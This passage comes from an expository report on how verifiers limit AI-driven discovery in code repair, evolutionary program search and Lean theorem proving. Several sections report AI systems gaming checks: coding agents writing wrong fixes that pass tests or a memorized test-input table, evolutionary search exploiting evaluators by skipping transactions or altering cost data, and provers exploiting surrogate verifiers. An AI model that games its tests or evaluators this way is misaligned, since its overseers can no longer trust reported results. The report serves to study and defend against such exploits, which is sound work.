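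Iyengar's 2026 results confirm the ceiling and add to it. For a single task, if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, the chance that it ends up with a correct one after N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

where a is the share of candidates the verifier accepts. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and only the precision is left.

The false-acceptance rate α depends on the generator. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Weaker models can still have lower precision, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, a weak model with a hit rate of 10% would have a precision of 88%, and a strong model with a hit rate of 90% would have a precision of 97%. On a frontier research problem, however, even a strong model may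 have a hit rate of 1%, and with an α of 31% its precision would be 3%.

Some verifiers can be adjusted for a stronger generator. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 models that score answers passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An ordinary test suite has no pass mark to reset, so its owners have to measure α again when they change the generator, and write new tests if α has risen.

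Better scoring can also raise the maximum accuracy, but not on every benchmark. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many AI verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for AI judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, the same method reached 43%, which was lower than a single judge's accuracy.

### When false negatives do serious harm

False negatives mainly reduce throughput. If the verifier rejects half of the good candidates, the system has to propose and check twice as many candidates to make the same number of discoveries. With α unchanged, precision also falls, from 9% to 5% in the example with one good candidate in 10,000, and checking more candidates doesn't raise it.

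That remedy works only when more attempts are available. Iyengar tested an AI verifier on an agent's fixes for SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the agent correctly fixed 32.5% of the bugs without the verifier's filtering and 25.1% with it. With more attempts, filtering helped, and the best pass mark became stricter.

More attempts don't help if the verifier rejects a good candidate every time. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a discovery loop will eventually find everything there is to find in a finite field. One condition is that every valid candidate has a minimum chance of being accepted. A verifier that always rejects one kind of valid discovery breaks that condition, and the loop may never find discoveries of that kind.

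Test suites reject correct programs fairly often. Brown and colleagues ran known correct programs through the tests for 122 competitive programming problems, and the tests for 35 of the problems rejected at least one. Some of these tests accepted only one particular output when several were valid. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions.

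AI judges have a similar weakness when candidates are better than their own work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In research, this could do the most harm to surprising results, which a judge is likely to have got wrong.

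### How search finds a verifier's flaws

So far, α has applied to a typical sample of bad candidates, but a search doesn't keep producing typical samples. Suppose one bad candidate in a million is an exploit with a perfect score. A developer who tests the verifier on 10,000 bad candidates has a 1% chance of finding one. A search that produces ten million will almost certainly find some, keep them because of their scores and use them as parents for new candidates. As the search continues, exploits make up a larger share of the candidates it proposes, and α rises.

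Retraining the generator on accepted candidates speeds this up. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, a candidate that keeps scoring higher than an alternative becomes more likely relative to it by the same factor in every round. If the factor were 1.5, an exploit would become 58 times as likely relative to the alternative after ten rounds. Pulling the generator back towards its original behaviour at each retraining limits this drift but doesn't remove the exploits already accepted. Repeating the check doesn't help much either, because an exploit can keep passing, whereas a lucky score usually falls on a second test.

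Rajan shows how much α can depend on effort. AI models tried to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing fix that behaved differently from the reference solution on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% with the same tests. Not every difference is an error, and the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on cases mentioned in the bug report are counted. The models were also told to cheat and could see part of the reference solution. Rajan then took 873 fixes that had passed their tests in ordinary training data, where nobody had asked for cheating, and ran them beside the reference solutions. Of these, 169 behaved differently on a case mentioned in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873.

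Longer searches don't reliably correct such errors. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system. The agents could run visible tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests and clearly worse on the hidden ones, with a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a compiler. The gap between visible and hidden tests remained as agents took more steps, and in several setups it grew.

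Most of the gap may come from ordinary bugs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by changing coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass. Leading models often passed anyway, and stronger models generally cheated more. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps, probably because its tasks could be solved honestly and stronger models were better at doing so. If so, exploits are most likely where honest solutions are hardest to find, which is also where discovery systems are most useful.

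### Repairing verifiers and hiding checks

Developers can respond by searching for exploits themselves. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could cheat on 16% of 1,968 computer tasks. They set up a loop in which one AI agent looks for exploits and another changes the verifier to block them. The system keeps a change only if a legitimate solution still passes. This cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero on a set of GPU programming tasks that share a single verifier. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

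Some of the same researchers got better results in a later version. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved each verifier into a separate environment that the agent being tested couldn't modify, then ran a similar loop. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. A weaker model made the repairs, which is encouraging for developers who expect to check systems more capable than their tools. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, 63.1% of its attacks still succeeded.

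Repairs can also introduce false negatives. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits rejected the reference solution. An AI judge was unreliable at identifying which repairs worked. Of its 61 verdicts that a test blocked an exploit and that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong. Running each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong fix it was meant to reject is more reliable. For one set of training data, this method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

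The timing of verifier repairs matters because the generator changes during training. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that repairs made before training miss flaws that the generator begins to exploit only after tens of updates. Its method therefore repairs verifiers during training.

Developers can also keep some checks hidden from the search. A hidden check can catch exploits aimed at the visible tests if it doesn't share their flaws, but it loses its value if the system uses it too often. Suppose a hidden check accepts one bad candidate in 1,000. If a system submits 1,000 different bad candidates and keeps any that pass, it has a 63% chance of keeping at least one. Once the system uses those verdicts to choose its next candidates, the hidden check becomes part of the search, and the developers need a new one.

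## Evolutionary program search

In evolutionary program search, software both proposes and checks candidate programs, and its logs record the resources each step uses. This makes the field well suited to testing whether checking limits the rate of discovery. AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Its predecessor at Google DeepMind, FunSearch, introduced the idea of searching for mathematical objects by editing the programs that build them.

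Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no closed loops of four links. A traditional search starts from a random network and adds or removes one link at a time. FunSearch would instead edit a short program that builds the whole network. Each edit needs a call to a language model, which takes vastly more computation than changing a link. But *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the search can need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. This is because short programs can build many of the best objects, but not most of the mediocre ones that trap a traditional search.

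### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) repeats the cycle from the circle-packing example. It draws a parent program, prompts a language model for an edit, runs the result and stores the score. The user marks the parts of a starting program that may change and writes the evaluation function, which can return several scores. Each prompt contains the parent program and, as inspiration, several earlier ones. The user can also add equations or whole research papers. To keep the search varied, the database keeps good programs of different kinds, not just the best overall, and maintains separate populations. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

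The system runs many cycles at once, and its developers tuned it for the total number of programs it can propose and check, not for the speed of any single cycle. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They attribute this to the wider range of ideas the language model is given, since programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently.

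### Fewer proposals, longer checks

FunSearch used small language models to edit a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples, so each check could take no more than about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits files of up to hundreds of lines, with stronger models and much more information in the prompt. Thousands of samples are enough, so a check can use around 100 compute-hours.

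A million checks of 20 minutes take about 333,000 hours, which is enough time for only 3,300 checks of 100 hours. Better proposals can therefore allow checks 300 times as long by cutting the number of checks from millions to thousands. Both times are upper limits, and most checks are much shorter. The two systems also differed in their models, prompts and amount of code, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of better proposals.

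Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of the model alone, on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. If a call to the expensive model costs 20 times as much overall, the cheap model has the lower total cost as long as one check costs less than 18 calls to the cheap model. When checks cost more than that, the expensive model has the lower total cost because it needs about half as many of them.

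On this problem the checks were short, and the cheap model beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the same model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs did better when a cheaper model contributed occasionally than when they used only the strongest models, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas were different.

### Making long checks practical

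AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade tests each new program on a small case first, then on progressively harder ones, and stops once the results are no longer promising.

Long checks also slow the search. A 100-hour check on one machine would delay the next generation by four days, but splitting it among 100 machines would cut the wait to about an hour. Splitting works only if the check consists of independent parts, such as runs of the same algorithm from many random starting points. Many of AlphaEvolve's checks can be split this way.

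For many mathematical problems, testing an object takes so little time that a language model can't compete with a traditional search that tries millions of them. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this with what they call search mode, in which each program that AlphaEvolve proposes is itself a search algorithm. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and scores it by the quality of the best object it finds. One slow model call can therefore start a search through millions of objects. Programs that explore broadly tend to score well early in a run, but programs that make fine adjustments tend to replace them later.

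In search mode, the evaluator spends most of its time producing new objects rather than checking that they are valid. The user also decides how long each program runs, so total evaluator time is proportional to the number of model calls. Long evaluator time is therefore weak evidence that checking limits discovery.

### Mathematical results

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best for this setting, which Volker Strassen published in 1969. The evaluator rounded each solution to integers or half-integers so it could check the result exactly. One of the matrix programs took 15 successive edits to develop, so running more verifiers in parallel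 could not have reduced the search to a single round. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models.

In the follow-up by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of 67 problems and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Other AI systems then proved some of the constructions correct, in one case in Lean.

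One of their experiments shows how much proposals can matter when the check stays the same. The task was to find a small Nikodym set, a type of point set in finite geometry, in a plane with q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually found one that left out about that many points. Extra checks would probably have helped less than this hint did. More generally, the system did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt.

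### What the checks cost

Georgiev and colleagues also tested the effect of parallelism by solving the function-overlap problem with 2, 5, 10 and 20 threads, averaging over 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20. With 20 threads, the system beat the published result much sooner than with 2, but it used more model calls in total. Each thread both proposed and checked programs, so the experiment can't show whether proposing or checking limited the speed.

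Checks took much more computing time in SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It improves SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. AI agents started from five solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code and made changes over 70 rounds. In each round, the system ran two solvers on 400 formulas each, giving each of the 800 runs its own processor node and a limit of 5,000 seconds. More hardware couldn't have shortened the round because competition rules require each solver to work on one thread.

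The checks took about 90,000 CPU-hours, which would cost $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices, while the model calls cost $1,938. Halving the price of checks would have lowered the total by 41% to 44%, compared with 13% to 18% if the model calls had been free. These costs exclude the work of the people who built the verifier, repaired serious errors and suggested strategies.

Yu and colleagues saved a lot of this computation by adding quick tests. At first, errors appeared only after a full evaluation, so each faulty solver wasted at least an hour and a half. Later solvers had to compile and handle 115 simple formulas before going further. The best final solver solved 347 formulas from the 2025 SAT Competition, compared with 334 for the competition's winner on the same hardware. The agents had used only material from the 2024 competition.

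In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, another NVIDIA team (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) searched for better ways to recover data from radio signals. Each of their two tasks took about four days on 16 graphics processors and $2,500 of model calls. Most of the running time went to evaluating candidates, and the team describes the evaluator as the usual bottleneck. But four days on 16 processors is 1,536 processor-hours, so the model calls were the larger expense if a processor-hour cost less than about $1.63.

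These checks simulate random transmissions and count the errors, so more precise scores take longer and leave time for fewer rounds of search. On the first task, the algorithms' accuracy stopped improving after 9 of the 60 rounds. The search then turned to making the algorithms faster, so it isn't clear whether further checks could have improved their accuracy.

The design also guards against false negatives. A good idea can look worthless if the first program that implements it is bad, so the system gives each idea to several AI workers. A language model then checks whether each program follows the idea. Without that check, the search might abandon ideas it had not properly tested.

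### Evolution against independent sampling

The best evidence that generating proposals can take more resources than verifying them comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They replayed the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods, with 200 proposals per run. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which revises its own rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search as it runs. For comparison, they generated 8,000 independent programs per task by giving the same model only the task description.

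An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. The evolutionary prompt is longer because it contains the parent program and examples from the database, and both grow during the run. Researchers usually compare the two approaches at equal numbers of proposals, which gives evolution about six times as many tokens. The table shows the results with equal numbers of tokens.

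| Task | Cost of an evolutionary proposal, in independent samples | Evolution's lead at equal token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 6.0 | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 5.8 | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 2% to 4% |
| Serving language models | 4.8 | Under 1% |

Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept producing improvements. On the other tasks, writing a fresh program often worked nearly as well and used far fewer tokens.

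Switching the comparison from equal proposals to equal token cost wasn't the main reason the leads were small, though. After Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited the evaluators, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal numbers of proposals and 7% at equal token cost. Eleven of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal numbers of proposals.

A small percentage difference can also matter a great deal. The best circle packings in these runs had a total radius of about 2.636, so a 4% lead puts independent sampling at about 2.53, far below the record of 2.634 that stood before AlphaEvolve. Independent sampling may still be good enough for an engineer who wants a decent schedule.

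The comparison also favours sampling in that it stops when the 8,000 samples run out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary logs. By then, doubling the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and less than 4% on every other task, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. The choice of model matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on the other three was 30%.

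Token counts leave out the cost of checks, which matters when checks are expensive. Suppose an evolutionary proposal costs as much as 5.7 independent samples, the average over the five tasks. If checks are free, the same budget buys 5.7 independent samples for every evolutionary proposal. If a check costs as much as an evolutionary proposal, that ratio falls to 1.7. At SATLUTION's prices, where checks cost five to seven times as much as proposals, the ratio would be 1.1 to 1.2, so comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals would be nearly fair.

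### Fixed strategies and agents that choose their own

No fixed search strategy seems to reliably propose better candidates. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta et al., 2026) compared 30 fixed strategies at equal budgets. According to the summary in *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026), none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full version of OpenEvolve came last.

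AgentDiscover lets an AI agent run the search instead. The agent decides which earlier candidates to read, conducts its own experiments and chooses when to submit a program for scoring. When it gets stuck, a new agent takes over with an empty context but the same database. In one test, systems had to rewrite a program for a simulated processor so that it ran in fewer cycles. AgentDiscover got it down to 1,016 cycles with $25 of model calls, while the best of four other systems reached 1,098 with $118. In a second run, AgentDiscover reached 1,010 cycles and the best of the others reached 1,139.

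All the systems used the same language model and evaluator, so AgentDiscover's lead came from how it searched. Part of the gain may still come from extra checking, because the agent can test a program before submitting it. Those tests don't count as submissions, and the budget covers only model calls. As in the experiment with threads, four agents running in parallel found good solutions sooner but didn't use less of the budget to find them.

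Better advice can also reduce the number of checks a search needs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had a second agent read the records of a search and write guidance for the next agent. In tests from 15 starting points, the next agent beat the previous best score within two submissions in 73% of cases with the guidance, compared with 33% without it. The guidance came from a stronger model than the one doing the search, so some of the benefit may reflect that model's ability.

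On harder problems, AI agents have had mixed results. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with OpenEvolve on improving existing optimization software. With the same model, an agent did better on an advanced solver for finding the shortest route through many cities, while OpenEvolve did better on factory scheduling. The agents' gains on the route solver were no larger than those from a simple parameter change, and the route solvers they wrote from scratch performed far worse than the experts' software. Computers can score these solvers automatically, so the agents seem to have been limited more by a lack of good proposals than by a lack of checks, although longer searches might have narrowed the gap.

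### Schedules that skipped the work

In the transaction-scheduling task in the studies by Oved and colleagues, the search found a flaw in its evaluator. A program receives three sets of 100 transactions and has to order each set so that the work finishes as early as possible. Its score is 1,000,000/(1 + total time). The best program that did all the work took 227 units of time and scored 4,386.

AdaEvolve found a program that scored 21,277. The program scheduled only one transaction from each of three sets of 100, so it finished in 46 units. The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw less obviously, leaving out about 45 transactions.

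Selection then spread the exploit. Oved and colleagues report that in the worst run, the top 69 programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that skipped transactions. But researchers usually keep the best result from several runs, which makes a rare exploit likely to be selected. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the exploit, so a run chosen at random has a 5% chance of being one of them, and a random set of ten of those 40 runs has a 44% chance of including at least one.

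To audit the results, the researchers reran the leading programs and counted the transactions. This took about six extra runs per search, because they only had to test programs that would beat the best valid one so far. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, compared with 1.14 times for OpenEvolve and 1.04 for EvoX. Afterwards, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve fell to 1.02, while EvoX stayed at 1.04 and moved from last place to first. The remaining differences are too small to support a firm ranking.

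Rerunning a program doesn't catch every exploit. In the broadcast-planning task, some programs altered the network data that the evaluator used to calculate costs. Their plans delivered all the data, but the evaluator calculated only a fraction of the true cost, and it repeated this error on every run. The researchers found the problem by comparing the altered network with the original. They found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators check the submitted circles or points directly.

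Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar flaws in evaluators taken from earlier work. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original evaluator, 0.103 ahead of the next system. With a corrected evaluator, it scored 0.795 and led by 0.016. The flaw affected the size of the apparent advance much more than the ranking of the systems.

Mathematical searches have the same problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at selected points, the search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. Some evaluators also relied on cheap language models, and the search could exploit their unreliable answers.

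Preventing programs from editing the evaluator, as Aït Aoudia and colleagues do, blocks only some exploits. The program that skipped 297 transactions, for example, did not edit the evaluator. SATLUTION has a stronger safeguard because its solvers must provide evidence for every answer. If a solver returns a solution, the verifier substitutes it into the formula. If the solver reports that no solution exists, a separate program checks its proof. These checks rejected many changes and slowed the search, but no solver that passed them gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

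## Automated theorem proving

SATLUTION's solvers had to supply proofs that a separate program could check. Proof assistants such as Lean extend this requirement to mathematics in general. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof. The theorem was the last to be formalized on a list of 100 that had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

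### What happens when Lean checks a proof

Lean first loads the definitions and theorems that a proof relies on. Most come from Mathlib, a community library with more than 250,000 theorems. The proof is usually a series of tactics, commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the next two stages. In elaboration, Lean works out what each tactic means, matches it with theorems in the library and records any errors or remaining goals. The proof kernel then checks that the resulting detailed proof is valid and proves the original theorem.

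*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* gives an example of how literally Lean elaborates a proof. The task was to prove that if x is a real number and 3/2/3 = x/10, then x = 5. An AI-written proof first stated that 3/2/3 = 1/2, which Lean accepted, and then tried to substitute this into the equation, which Lean rejected. The first line didn't mention real numbers, so Lean interpreted it as a statement about whole numbers. Lean rounds down when dividing whole numbers, so both sides equaled 0 and the line was true, but it couldn't be substituted into an equation about real numbers.

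A file can also compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. *AXLE* lists common ways this happens with AI-written proofs. The file may contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept a missing proof. It may add an axiom that assumes what it should prove, or state a weaker theorem. Strict checkers therefore compare the theorem with a separately stored statement and list every axiom the proof depends on. They normally allow only Lean's three standard axioms.

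### Why false positives are so rare

Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a person, a language model or a faulty tactic produced the proof. A false positive would require a flaw in the kernel or a way around it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent example in Lean, a soundness bug that could let it accept a false proof. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages.

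The largest test of this method came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

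The certificate rests on four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Assuming standard set theory, two of those kernels are formally proven to be unable to accept a false proof. The kernels checked an exported copy containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

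Kernels could share mistakes, as AI judges do, but they all apply the same few precise rules, which makes errors much less likely. Nobody has measured α for a set of kernels, but it must be far lower than for any other verifier in this field.

False negatives are more common but usually easy to fix. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that older versions of two checkers declined the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. Another checker hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised it.

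### Where the time goes

In AXLE's test on competition proofs, run on an eight-processor machine, reloading Mathlib for each proof raised the median time from about 1 second to 5.1 seconds. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which loading took tens of seconds, while elaboration took about 0.2 seconds once the library was loaded.

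With the library in memory, throughput depends mainly on the number of processors. AXLE handled 0.29 proofs a second when it checked one at a time and 2.09 when it checked eight at a time. With 16 at a time, throughput stayed at 2.09 and the median latency rose from 1 second to 4.7, because the proofs shared the same eight processors.

Larger worker pools are much faster. *Learning Lean Feedback*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, compares EPFL's checking pipeline with Kimina Lean Server, a widely used alternative. With 64 workers each, Kimina took a mean of 0.164 seconds of elapsed time per proof and EPFL's pipeline took 0.179. At those rates, either could check about half a million proofs a day. The type of proof also matters a lot. On different hardware, EPFL's pipeline checked only 0.835 candidates a second from three AI provers, about a seventh of its earlier rate.

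Strict checks against deliberate cheating take longer. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, AXLE's own strict check took a median of 1 second, while Comparator, which also rechecks every definition and theorem the proof loads, took a median of 96 seconds. The two agreed on all 938 candidates for which Comparator finished within ten minutes, and only 58 of those were valid. An evaluation cascade would work well here. Comparator took about 151,000 seconds for the full set. If AXLE checked all 1,000 first and Comparator checked only the 60 or so that passed, the total would be roughly 18,000 seconds, assuming valid proofs take Comparator about as long as the average candidate.

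### Predicting Lean's verdicts on GPUs

Proof checking can still be a bottleneck when developers train a language model to write proofs. In each training step, the model writes a batch of proofs and receives a reward for each one that Lean accepts. The next step can't start until the rewards arrive. At EPFL, 64 Lean workers took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs. Writing the proofs and updating the model took another 630 seconds, so checking took about 40% of each step.

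The EPFL team built a surrogate verifier that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and predicts Lean's verdicts. It consists of two language models trained on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked. One model predicts whether a proof is valid. If it predicts yes, the other copies the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The surrogate accepts a proof only if neither model predicts a failure.

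On 68,932 candidates from three AI provers, the surrogate agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time and wrongly rejected 2.6% of valid proofs. Since 40.8% of the candidates were valid, these figures imply that it accepted about 19% of the invalid ones, so about 78% of the proofs it accepted were valid. If only one candidate in 100 were valid and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. The surrogate is therefore much better suited to giving rough rewards in training than to certifying proofs.

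On one GPU, the surrogate processed 3.5 candidates a second, 4.2 times as many as the pool of 64 Lean workers. In training, the team ran the surrogate and Lean at the same time and stopped Lean when the surrogate finished, after about 90 seconds. By then Lean had checked about 43% of the candidates. The system used Lean's verdicts for those and the surrogate's predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by 31%, from 1,050 seconds to 720. Instant checking would have shortened it by 40%.

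The faster training worked about as well. The table shows the share of 488 competition problems that the resulting models solved with one attempt at each. Lean itself checked these final answers.

| Source of rewards | Time per training step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit per proof | 1,050 s | 62.4% |
| Lean and surrogate together | 720 s | 62.2% |
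| Lean, 13-second limit per proof | 720 s | 59.8% |

Shortening Lean's time limit saved as much time as the surrogate but gave a worse model, probably because a proof can be slow to check and still be valid. Even with a limit of 60 seconds, 870 proofs ran out of time in one sample of about 24,600. When allowed ten minutes for each, Lean reached a verdict on 797 of them, of which 58% were valid. The surrogate accepted 80% of these valid proofs, which the 60-second limit had rejected.

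The surrogate accepted a growing share of invalid proofs as the model trained on its verdicts, from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. Weaker surrogates did much worse. When the first of the two language models was used alone with a stricter pass mark, the share it accepted rose from 37% to 74%. A smaller and much faster model reached 99.6%, and the prover trained with it solved fewer problems than before training. These results are consistent with the provers learning to exploit the surrogates. Lean's verdicts seem to have limited the damage. A model trained with the two-model surrogate but without Lean solved 59.0% of the problems.

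A surrogate can also rank candidates to set the order in which Lean checks them, which avoids false positives because Lean still verifies every accepted proof. The team tested this on sets of about 27 attempts at undergraduate problems, counting only sets with at least one valid proof. The ranking helped mainly when Lean could check few attempts. With one check per set, Lean found a valid proof in 57% of sets using the surrogate's ranking and 48% using a random choice. With eight checks per set, the figures were 90% and 88%.

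### When processor cores are plentiful

The EPFL team used 64 workers, the most it could readily get on a shared university cluster. Larger projects have far more capacity. Kimina-Prover, a model that writes Lean proofs, used 640 processor cores for checking during training, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used thousands for its search.

With 640 workers, a surrogate has little to offer. Checking 1,024 proofs in 420 seconds with 64 workers takes about 26 worker-seconds per proof, so 640 workers would ideally finish the same batch in 42 seconds, or about 60 if a slow proof used its full time limit. Either would be faster than the surrogate's 90 seconds. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the team's own pool barely sped up beyond 64 workers. But if extra cores do help, they also give exact verdicts instead of the surrogate's estimates.

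Training the surrogate's two models took 728 GPU-hours, and using it saved about 130 GPU-hours per training run. It would take about six runs to recover the compute spent on training, not counting the work of collecting the data.

### Finding proofs usually costs more than checking them

Outside training, finding a proof usually takes far more resources than checking it. OpenAI put the token cost of solving ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At the cloud prices reported for SATLUTION, $200 would buy at least 1,300 hours of processor time, enough for AXLE to check more than a million competition proofs.

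Even the Riemann proof was quick to check by this standard. According to Sutherland, the fastest kernel needed 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half thread-hours, which would cost less than a dollar at the same cloud prices. These figures exclude compiling 17 million lines and exporting the proof, but people had finished both within a day of the release.

Formalization can be fast. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

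Ganguly and colleagues' results also suggest that finding proofs is harder than checking them. Their system, EasyProver, can run hundreds of AI agents on one theorem and adds Lean servers as demand grows. It proved 669 of 672 problems from a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition. Given 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements about the behaviour of real programs, it proved 1,054. Since the system could add checking capacity as needed, the unproved statements probably needed better ideas or more search time, although some may have been false. The team didn't test how varying the number of Lean servers affected the results, so this evidence is indirect.

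Some formal proofs take enormous resources to check. One project used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸, a range in which nobody had doubted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the build took more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer. Such a proof consists mostly of calculation, all of which Lean has to check. The general proof covers every height and takes a tiny fraction of the computation to check, so a better idea can also reduce the computation that checking requires.

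### When a correct proof answers the wrong question

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Such mismatches are much more common than kernel bugs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's estimate that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

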